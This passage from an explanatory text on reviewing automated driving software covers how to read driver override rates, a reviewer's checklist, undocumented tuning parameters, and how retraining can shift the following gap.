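Overrides can reveal faults quickly. If 40 drivers brake at the same motorway exit in a week, the map or the planner is probably wrong there. The maker can replay each scene without the driver's action to estimate what the car would have done. It should separate overrides that correct a fault from accidental ones and from those made because the driver wanted to go faster.

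The overall rate is much harder to interpret. In this invented example, it halves after an update for one of two reasons. All figures are per 10,000 kilometres.

| | Situations needing an override | Share that drivers catch | Overrides | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| After: the car drives better | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| After: drivers pay less attention | 10 | 45% | 4.5 | 5.5 |

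The maker would see the same fall from 9 to 4.5 in both cases, but drivers would miss 11 times as many dangerous situations in the second. To tell the cases apart, the maker needs measures that don't depend on the driver noticing danger, such as how often emergency braking or the safety envelope intervenes on the same roads. That rate should fall too if the car has improved. If drivers have become less attentive, the rate will stay the same or rise, and the remaining overrides will come later. Longer glances away from the road would also suggest that drivers have become less attentive.

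### A reviewer's checklist

1. Can someone who didn't build the system explain each function after reading the file?
2. Does every input have a working range, and every output a limit?
3. For inputs to a learned model, has the maker measured their effects and stated which combinations it tested?
4. Does every safety-relevant rule have a reason, a source, an owner, a test and a version?
5. Do the tests include cases just inside and just outside each limit?
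6. Does each claim in the safety case have its own evidence, and has anyone tried to disprove it?
7. Is the software in the test car the software that customers will receive?
8. Which scenes does the new version fail that the old one passed?
9. Could an investigator reconstruct a decision from the stored data?
10. Does the maker track overrides together with glances and emergency interventions?

The seventh question is meant to catch documents that describe the system the engineers intended to build rather than the one they built. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing's original safety analysis gave 0.6 degrees as the most MCAS could move the 737 MAX's tail at a time, but the version that entered service could move it by 2.5 degrees. A discrepancy in a car could be much smaller. If an engineer raises the permitted braking in the lane-change rule from 3 to 3.5 m/s² during tuning and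 forgets to update the file, the required gap shrinks from 50 to 47 metres. Tests at 45 and 65 metres would not reveal the change, but a test at 48 metres would.

The file omits other parameters because nobody thinks of them as driving rules. For example, a perception network may give each possible object a score, and the software may ignore anything below 0.5. Raising that threshold to 0.7 reduces braking for shadows but may make the software ignore motorcycles, even though no rule about motorcycles has changed. The maker can generate a list of all adjustable numbers from the released software and compare it with the file. Each number then needs either an entry or a reason for leaving it out.

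Retraining a model can change how a car drives even when the documented rules and parameters stay the same. Suppose a maker adds recordings from a crowded city to the training data, and the model learns to follow at 1.7 seconds instead of two. At 30 metres per second, the car now drives nine metres closer to the one ahead. The documentation should therefore state a permitted range for important behaviour, such as a following gap of 1.9 to 2.3 seconds, and the maker should have to explain any release that falls outside it.
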